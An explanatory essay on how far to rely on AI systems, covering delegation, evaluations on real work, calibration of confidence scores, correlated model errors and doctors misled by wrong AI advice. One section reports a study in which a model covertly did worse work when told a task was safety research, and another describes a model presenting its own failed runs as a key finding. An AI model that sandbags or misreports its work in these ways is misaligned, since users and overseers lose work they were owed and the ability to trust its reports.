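Whether to delegate a task depends on how long checking takes as well as on the success rate. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do the task, *c* the time needed to check the agent's work and *p* the agent's chance of success. If the person must redo failed work from scratch, delegating takes on average

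*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

hours of the person's time. That is less than *T* only when *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. For a four-hour task that takes an hour to check, an agent with a 79% success rate brings the person's time down to about 1.8 hours. At 25% the average is exactly four hours, so delegating saves nothing. The formula is crude, since half-finished code often saves some work and a reviewer of AI-written code can miss a fault. But it does show why a researcher might sensibly hand over the monitoring and keep the serving code.

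### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI graded models by hand on jobs its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees.

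In November Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, but on Epoch's work Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Some of that gap may be luck, because a dozen or so tasks is a small sample.

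Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. Its designers chose fields where they expect frontier models to have the most impact and deliberately left out government and real estate. Astra ties with Fable on the index, trails it on Epoch's work and leads on GDPx. These results can all be right because each averages over different tasks, but an estate agent would learn little from any of them.

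An average of 65% also makes the work seem more useful than it is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) wrote in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work from the October round if a person had submitted it. The criteria a model meets may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

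Two failures from that round show how much the effort of checking can vary. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and produced a chart crammed with information, which a designer would notice at a glance. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. Catching the mistake required checking the experiment's setup, which takes far longer than looking at a chart.

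In November, models doing research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference undermines the simple remedy of asking a model to review its own work, because a model that cannot recognise the better of two reports will probably not know when its own needs rewriting.

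### Exact answers and finished work

Other tests of the same models gave results that seem hard to reconcile with Epoch's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Allowing for chance in a sample of 50, its success rate on such problems is probably about 90% or higher. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

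The same model did far worse at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real paid projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, the highest in that comparison.

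| Test | Work | How graded | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October | Research tasks of two to four hours | Estimated by OpenAI | Tasks finished without human help | 46% |
| Epoch AI, November | Epoch's own work | By hand, against a list of criteria | Average share of criteria met | Fable 5.2: 82%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |
| TheoPhysEval | Physics calculations | Final answer | Correct answers | GPT-6 Astra: 98% |
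| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | By people, against a professional's work | Projects at least as good as the professional's | Fable 5.2: 41.3%; GPT-6 Astra: about 21% |

Part of the gap arises because Epoch gives partial credit, whereas a freelance project either passes or fails. A project can have many requirements, and a client may reject it over one bad failure. If a model met each of 17 requirements 95% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would meet all 17 in only 42% of projects.

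The tasks also differ in how much they specify. A well-defined calculation has one correct answer, and the problem contains what the solver needs to find it. A client who asks for an animation leaves many choices open, such as what to emphasise and when the work is good enough to send. Epoch's October results fit this explanation, since the leading models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis and worst on tasks that called for broader judgment.

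OpenAI's results fit less well with the idea that agents are more reliable on well-defined tasks. Serving code is fairly well defined, since it has to run and return the right output, yet agents succeeded at it only a quarter of the time. They did well at monitoring a training run, which seems to need more judgment. Perhaps researchers kept the easy serving code for themselves or gave agents unusually hard pieces of it. A user can make a reasonable first guess about reliability from how well defined a task is, but that guess cannot replace a test.

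### The same work under another description

Even a test on the right kind of task can mislead if it describes the work differently than users do. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work was research on making models more capable, but about 10% when told it was safety research. The model did not tell users that it was doing worse work.

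OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work and found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. It did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. After a refusal, the user would at least have known to find another way to do the work. Users get no such warning when weak work looks like an honest attempt, and OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed such work.

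The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a team that had tested it carefully would have had no reason to expect one in its successor. The finding covers one model and one contrast, so it does not show that every change of wording matters. It is still a good reason to test a model with the instructions staff actually use, including what they say about the purpose of the work.

### How quickly the results go out of date

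When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the benchmark's freelance projects to a professional standard. In a later round by the Center for AI Safety, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, and by November 2026 Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Some of the rise came from better software around the models. Even so, a manager who ruled out AI for freelance work because of the first result would have been relying on badly outdated evidence a year later.

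Epoch has already removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Staff who kept redrawing those charts by hand would be under-relying on the model.

A new version of a model may not improve at every task. Claude Fable rose from 65% in October to 82% in November on Epoch's work, while GPT Astra's newer version scored 65%, the same as the old one. If the two rounds were comparable, only Fable improved on this work, even though the newer Astra shared the top of the index. A user therefore cannot assume that a new version is better at a particular job because it scores higher elsewhere, and some updates may make a model worse at that job.

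### Keeping a private test set

Users can deal with much of this by testing models on their own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends picking real tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them and checking again as models improve. A law firm might collect old research questions whose answers its lawyers have verified. The set should include both routine and awkward cases, grouped by kind.

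Keeping the tasks private makes the results more trustworthy. Developers sometimes train models towards well-known benchmarks, and a model trained on the answers may do worse on new work. Solutions can also fit the visible examples too closely. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes a study in which systems that scored above 90 on the examples they could see averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. Part of the drop came from failures to run, and part came from solutions adapted to the examples. Similarly, a firm that keeps rewording its instructions until the model passes every test task can end up with instructions that fit those tasks too closely. It can check for this by reserving some tasks for the final test.

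The graders should write down what counts as acceptable before they see any output. They should also grade without knowing which model or person produced each piece, because someone who already likes a model may forgive its mistakes. Mixing in employees' work helps hide the source and shows whether people meet the standard. The model under test should not grade itself, given the preference for its own work that Epoch found. Recording its stated confidence beside each grade takes little effort and will show whether that confidence predicts its errors.

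Small sets can answer some questions but not others. These are the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, for a model that succeeds on 80% of the tasks:

| Tasks | Successes | Range of plausible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

Twenty tasks of one kind are too few to show whether a model is right 75% or 85% of the time, but they can reveal a difference as large as the one OpenAI found between monitoring and serving code. If the model succeeded on 5 of 20 tasks of another kind, the range for those tasks would be 11% to 47%, which does not overlap with the range for the first kind. A difference that large is often enough to decide where to concentrate review.

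Small tests can miss rare but serious errors. A model that makes a disastrous mistake once in 200 contracts has about a 78% chance of getting through a test of 50 without making one. A clean result on a small set is therefore a poor reason to stop reviewing work in which a single error could be ruinous.

The user should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, since the software around a model can affect its results. It helps to compare the old and new versions task by task. Suppose a firm reruns 40 tasks after an update, and 8 that used to fail now succeed while 2 that used to succeed now fail. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the net gain of 6 is only weak evidence of improvement. Running each task several times would help separate real changes from luck. The 2 new failures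 deserve the closest look, because staff may have stopped checking that kind of work when the old version did it well.

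## Confidence scores as a guide to when to rely

A private test set shows how often a model is right on a kind of task, but a user also has to decide whether to check a particular answer. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer to help with that decision. The score can guide reliance only if it correlates at least somewhat with correctness and the user responds to it sensibly.

### Calibration and sorting

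Confidence calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right.

Researchers usually check confidence scores by grouping answers into bands. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model included only conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and stated its estimate for each. It then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded conjectures that were already resolved or not clearly formulated, leaving 87. The model resolved nine, which is impressive for open problems but far short of the 54 its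 estimates implied.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Resolved | Success rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90.0 |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each band:

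(42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) / 87 = 51.3 points.

A perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of zero, but a system can also reach zero and be useless for deciding which answers to check. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that this happens when a model gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. If Sol Ultra had put its chance at 10.3% for every conjecture, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped a mathematician choose which conjecture to try first.

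The scores the model actually gave were more useful, although they were much too high. Their AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis model, was 0.714, so a randomly chosen conjecture that the model resolved had about a 71% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen one that it did not. The model resolved four (24%) of the 17 conjectures it had scored at 75% or higher, and five (7%) of the other 70.

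Overconfidence is much easier to fix than poor sorting. Anyone with enough test results can relabel the scores, so that "80 to 89%" becomes "about 37%", although eight conjectures are too few to estimate that figure precisely. Relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the AUROC, so it cannot fix scores that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

A supplier that advertises only a low ECE therefore leaves out resolution, which is how much accuracy varies between high and low confidence scores. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of measuring a model's confidence. Stated confidence had an ECE of 3.6 points and a signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour had 4.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the consensus signal had more than twice the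 resolution.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Sol Ultra scored 0.351 on the conjectures, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50% confidence every time.

### Accepting some answers and deferring the rest

The simplest way to use a confidence score is to accept the AI's answer when the score is above some threshold and send every other case to a person. This is called deferral. Its results can be described by coverage, which is the share of cases where the AI's answer is accepted, and the error rate among those answers.

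In an invented example, a well-calibrated system handles 1,000 cases. It gets 480 right of the 500 where its confidence is at least 90%, 170 of the 200 where its confidence is between 80% and 90%, and 195 of the 300 where its confidence is below 80%. A person working alone gets 85% right, whichever cases they receive.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers | Cases for the person | Right answers overall |
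|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 4.0% | 500 | 905 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.1% | 300 | 905 |
| None | 100% | 15.5% | 0 | 845 |

The 90% threshold produces no more right answers overall than the 80% threshold, because the person is no better than the system on the 200 cases with confidence scores in the 80s. It looks safer because fewer of the accepted answers are wrong, but it gives the person 200 more cases to do. If all errors are equally harmful, the threshold should go where the system's measured accuracy drops below the person's.

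Deciding when to defer cases to a person requires knowing how well people do on those cases, which may be hard for people as well as the AI. If the person got only 60% of the 300 lowest-confidence cases right, deferring them would yield 180 right answers, 15 fewer than leaving them to the AI.

A threshold also fails if the scores are inflated. Sol Ultra resolved three of the nine conjectures with a stated chance of success of at least 80%. A mathematician who gave it only those conjectures might have expected it to resolve most of them.

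Some systems replace stated confidence with self-agreement, which is how often a model gives its most common answer when asked the same question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from older OpenAI models to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of cases, but its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. It was wrong in 52% of all cases, so deferring the rest would have barely lowered the error rate among the answers kept. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, met the same threshold on 59% of cases and was wrong in 28% of those, compared with 42% overall. The larger model was more consistent mostly because it repeated its wrong answers more often.

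### How well language models know when they are right

Stated confidence is attractive because anyone can ask for it without access to a model's internal workings. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A person who guessed among the four options and always reported 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

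ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That is a weak example, given that its Brier score matched the winner's to three decimal places. A better one is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the test, but this result is a good reason not to assume that an update has improved a model's confidence scores.

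Scores from different models may not mean the same thing either. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on questions about images of charts and tables:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |

Someone who asked both Gemini and Claude and always took the more confident answer would tend to pick the less accurate model. Sánchez also tested models on financial questions that required several linked searches through a folder of documents, and describes them as equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

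One cause is that models use only a small part of the confidence scale. Wang and colleagues found that three small reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and that their confidence in wrong answers also clustered at a few high values. Training that penalised one of these models for miscalibration lowered its ECE but did not improve its sorting. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Adding a training stage with examples spread across the whole scale improved both calibration and sorting, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

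*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer presented as theirs than in one presented as the user's, largely regardless of whether it was right. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model. Presenting a model's answer as somebody else's may therefore give a more useful confidence score, though this is worth testing on questions with known answers.

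### What people do with a confidence label

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. They also rated the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 4. The AI was a script that answered exactly half the puzzles correctly. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

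The researchers scripted the labels too. On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which they called calibrated. On seven, it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, which they called miscalibrated. On the remaining five, it had medium confidence.

With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones, though the 2-point gain may have been due to chance. The researchers' score for appropriate reliance, which mainly rewards following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, was 0.47 on the calibrated puzzles and 0.25 on the miscalibrated ones.

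Fregosi and colleagues reported over-reliance and under-reliance as odds. Converted to percentages, they show how strongly people followed the labels:

| AI's confidence | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 35% | 32% |
| Medium | 59% | 7% |
| Low | 86% | 12% |

When the AI was right but had low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it about six times in seven. High confidence got many more of them to switch, but it also led nearly a third of those who had started with a right answer to switch to a wrong one.

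Participants rated high-confidence advice more useful on average (2.48) than low-confidence advice (1.87), even though a low confidence score on a wrong answer is a valuable warning. Their ratings differed much less between calibrated puzzles (2.21) and miscalibrated ones (2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when confidence and correctness did not match. That is possible, but a difference of 0.12 between two different sets of puzzles is weak evidence for it.

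The 20-point gain is closer to the value of a label that is always right than to what a real calibrated system would deliver. Calibration normally describes a system over many cases, but this experiment applied the word to single answers. A system that is right on 90% of its 90%-confidence answers is perfectly calibrated, yet one in ten of those answers would count as miscalibrated here. Every participant also saw both kinds of puzzle from the same AI, whose high and low labels matched its correctness on only 8 of 15 puzzles, little better than chance. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, and everyone solved them in the same order.

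An earlier experiment came closer to ordinary use, because each participant worked with only one kind of system. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was 70% accurate in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. Help from the AI raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 points in the calibrated group, 7.2 in the overconfident group and 6.5 in the underconfident group. Displaying confidence ten points too high thus reduced the benefit by about 40%, and displaying it ten points too low reduced the benefit by about 45%.

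Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people what kind of AI they had and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their results barely improved. With the overconfident AI, misuse (following wrong advice) fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but disuse (rejecting right advice) rose from 73.2% to 80.4%. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2-point gain without the warning.

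After the warning, people lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. It would have been sensible just to subtract about ten points from each score. A developer who knows that a system is overconfident should correct the scores before anyone sees them, because many users will overcorrect if they are only given a warning.

### A team with two AIs

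Experts who can compare several AIs may pay little attention to confidence scores. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team drafted two AI agents. On bonus questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation before settling on a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent and 81.7% for the final answers.

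Gor and colleagues, following Schemmer and colleagues' approach, found that reliance errors were rare, with under-reliance at 3.9% and over-reliance at 1.7%. The paper also reports that teams adopted correct AI answers 94.4% of the time, which implies slightly more under-reliance, but even that is far below the rates in the hotel-review experiment. Rates this low are unlikely in most jobs, because the players were experts and a correct answer to a trivia question is often easier to recognise than to remember.

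Teams did much worse than these averages in two situations. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%. When one AI repeated the team's own wrong guess, under-reliance rose to 64.5%, so most teams in that position rejected a right answer from the other AI. An AI can therefore do harm by confirming a mistake that a person has already made.

One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave when revising their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AIs for 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0% and confidence scores for 2.2%. Teams that followed the confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time.

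Ignoring the agents' confidence scores was reasonable because different people had built the agents and their scores had no common scale. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept that answer.

Track records were a better guide. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later. Unlike the people Li and colleagues warned about miscalibration, these players could watch particular agents succeed and fail over many questions and learn which ones to believe.

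Gor and colleagues also report that every decision in which teams cited agreement between the AIs was correct. This is hard to reconcile with teams abandoning right answers because both AIs were wrong, unless the recorded reasons covered only some of the decisions. Either way, the value of agreement depends on how often the AIs make the same mistakes.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Two models with error rates *p₁* and *p₂* are both wrong with probability

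*p₁p₂* + *ρ*√[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)],

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to show how much shared errors matter. In their example, one model errs 10% of the time and the other 5%. On yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same, the formula gives:

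| Relation between the errors | Both models wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Second model makes all its errors where the first does | 5.0% | 5.3% |

Agreement between the two models is excellent evidence that an answer is right if their errors are independent, but if the better model errs only where the other one does, agreement adds nothing to the better model's answer, which would have been wrong only 5% of the time on its own.

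Real models fall in between. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of roughly 0.3 among 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

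Asking more models helps less than one might expect. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

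Models from different developers may still make correlated errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family, 0.26 compared with 0.36. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the verdicts. Chen (2026) tested 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and found that combining them rarely beat the best one unless something indicated which model to use for each question. The gains came from combining models that failed on different questions.

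An independent review therefore needs a different source of evidence, such as running the code or reading the original document. An easier but partial check is to ask the models about a claim and, separately, its opposite. If they accept both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, a reviewer can tell they have made an error without knowing the right answer. This check misses wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

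### When to display a score and when to use it for sorting

Showing confidence scores is most likely to help when the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones and the user can act on a low score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) found that users overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they saw its default explanations. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence brought users' estimates closer to its real accuracy and helped users tell right answers from wrong ones.

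Better-calibrated trust does not always lead to better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell which answers within a confidence band were wrong. A user who sees a score of 80% can expect about one in five such answers to be wrong, but needs knowledge that the AI lacks, or time to check, to identify which ones.

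Other features of an answer can affect reliance. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time. A modest confidence score may have little effect when it appears beside a long, fluent explanation.

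Displays of uncertainty can discourage people from checking an AI's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing people where a model was unsure. Marking uncertainty in individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking it at the level of relations led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They may have assumed from the marks that someone had already checked the answers.

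For these reasons, an organisation with many similar cases may do better to use the scores to send low-scoring cases to a person than to display them and rely on each employee to interpret them well. It should set the threshold from its own test results and repeat the test when the model or the cases change. It should also have someone check a random sample of the answers above the threshold, because nobody would otherwise review them and a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time.

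## Doctors given wrong advice by an AI

Sending an AI's doubtful answers to a person helps only if that person can recognise a wrong one. In a hospital, that person is usually a doctor. Researchers have tested how well doctors do this by giving them wrong advice and counting how often they followed it.

### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

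The researchers had scripted the AI's verdicts. Participants heard four blocks of ten recordings, with five normal and five abnormal recordings in each block. The AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the sound wave shown on the screen also came from a different recording than the one being played, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

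Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them also had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's advice, and the accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly from block to block. So the advice caused the drop, since the later recordings were probably no harder and participants had not simply got tired.

The last block was particularly misleading because the AI answered every yes-or-no question wrongly. It therefore agreed with participants whenever they were wrong and disagreed whenever they were right. Anyone who had worked this out could have scored 100% by reversing the AI's answers.

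Few people noticed the decline. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly whether the system had changed. The experiment never showed them the correct answers, so their main clue was how often they disagreed with the AI. If a person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a fraction

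*h*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *h*)*p*

of cases. Someone who is right 75% of the time would expect to disagree with this AI on 3 cases in the first block, 4.5 in the second, 5 in the third and 7.5 in the last. A change from 3 to 4.5 is easy to put down to chance. Even a clear rise in disagreement does not show which side has got worse.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their first answers had dropped significantly by the third block, although the answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth block. This evidence is modest because confidence and trust fell by similar amounts overall. Across all participants, confidence in the final answer fell by 0.35 points on a five-point scale between the first block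 and the last, and trust fell by 0.37.

It is plausible, though, because participants who believed the instructions had good reason to defer to the AI. Suppose again that a person is right 75% of the time and thinks the AI is right 96% of the time. In 100 cases they would expect 27 disagreements, with the AI right in 24 of them, so switching to the AI's answer would be sensible. The mistake was to assume that a figure from an earlier validation still applied to the system they were using.

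The trial has important limits. Every participant met the blocks in the same order, and no comparison group used an AI that stayed reliable, so the order may have affected the results. It is also unclear how much of the poor performance in the last block came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatch between sound and picture. The AI's failure was abrupt and extreme, whereas even random guessing would be right on about half of a balanced set. A real malfunction might be slight or intermittent, which would probably make it harder to notice, as would the tiredness and time pressure of a working hospital. But a doctor there could also examine the patient and compare the AI's verdict with other information.

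### Asking for a first answer

Half the participants had to answer first, as a test of cognitive forcing. In theory, a doctor who has already formed a judgment will weigh the AI's answer as further evidence and be less likely to adopt it without thinking. Raees and Papangelis listed the technique among the few that seem to improve reliance, though most of the experiments they reviewed used novices.

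Making participants answer before they saw the AI's verdict did not help here. The two groups did about equally well overall, and in the last block those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. This does not establish that answering first does harm, because with two groups of 24 and such varied individual scores, a gap that large in one block would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

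*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of diagnosis with a chatbot, had a similar result. Doctors who used the AI scored higher than those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Scores were 3 percentage points higher when the AI went first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case, but it doesn't help them decide who is right when they and the AI disagree. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, participants who gave their own answers first became less accurate after seeing the AI's verdicts, so they must have given up some correct answers. To resolve a disagreement well, they would have needed evidence about the AI's current accuracy or a third source of information on the patient.

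A doctor's first answer is also less useful as a check if the AI sees it. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, highlights an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the chatbot trial. The AI's answer included all three of a doctor's proposed diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen them, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. A doctor may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it partly repeats the doctor's own answer, much as an alert from the sepsis model could reflect a doctor's own order for a blood culture. Software that asks for a first answer should therefore keep it from the AI.

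First answers may be more useful to the hospital than to the doctor who gives them. One doctor can't learn much from a rise in disagreements from 3 in ten to 4.5 in ten. If a hospital pooled 240 first answers from many doctors, the same rise would take the expected total from 72 to 108, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The hospital could then have the AI investigated before it got any worse. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers, with tools that track a system's behaviour across many patients, may be better able to detect malfunctions than doctors treating one patient at a time.

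### Experience and training

Specialists reading familiar kinds of images can be misled too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they were told came from an AI. After ten practice cases with only correct suggestions, the radiologists graded 40 more, 12 of which came with a wrong suggestion.

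| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct on all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to answer correctly. Even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong. The figures don't include readings without a suggestion, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder to read.

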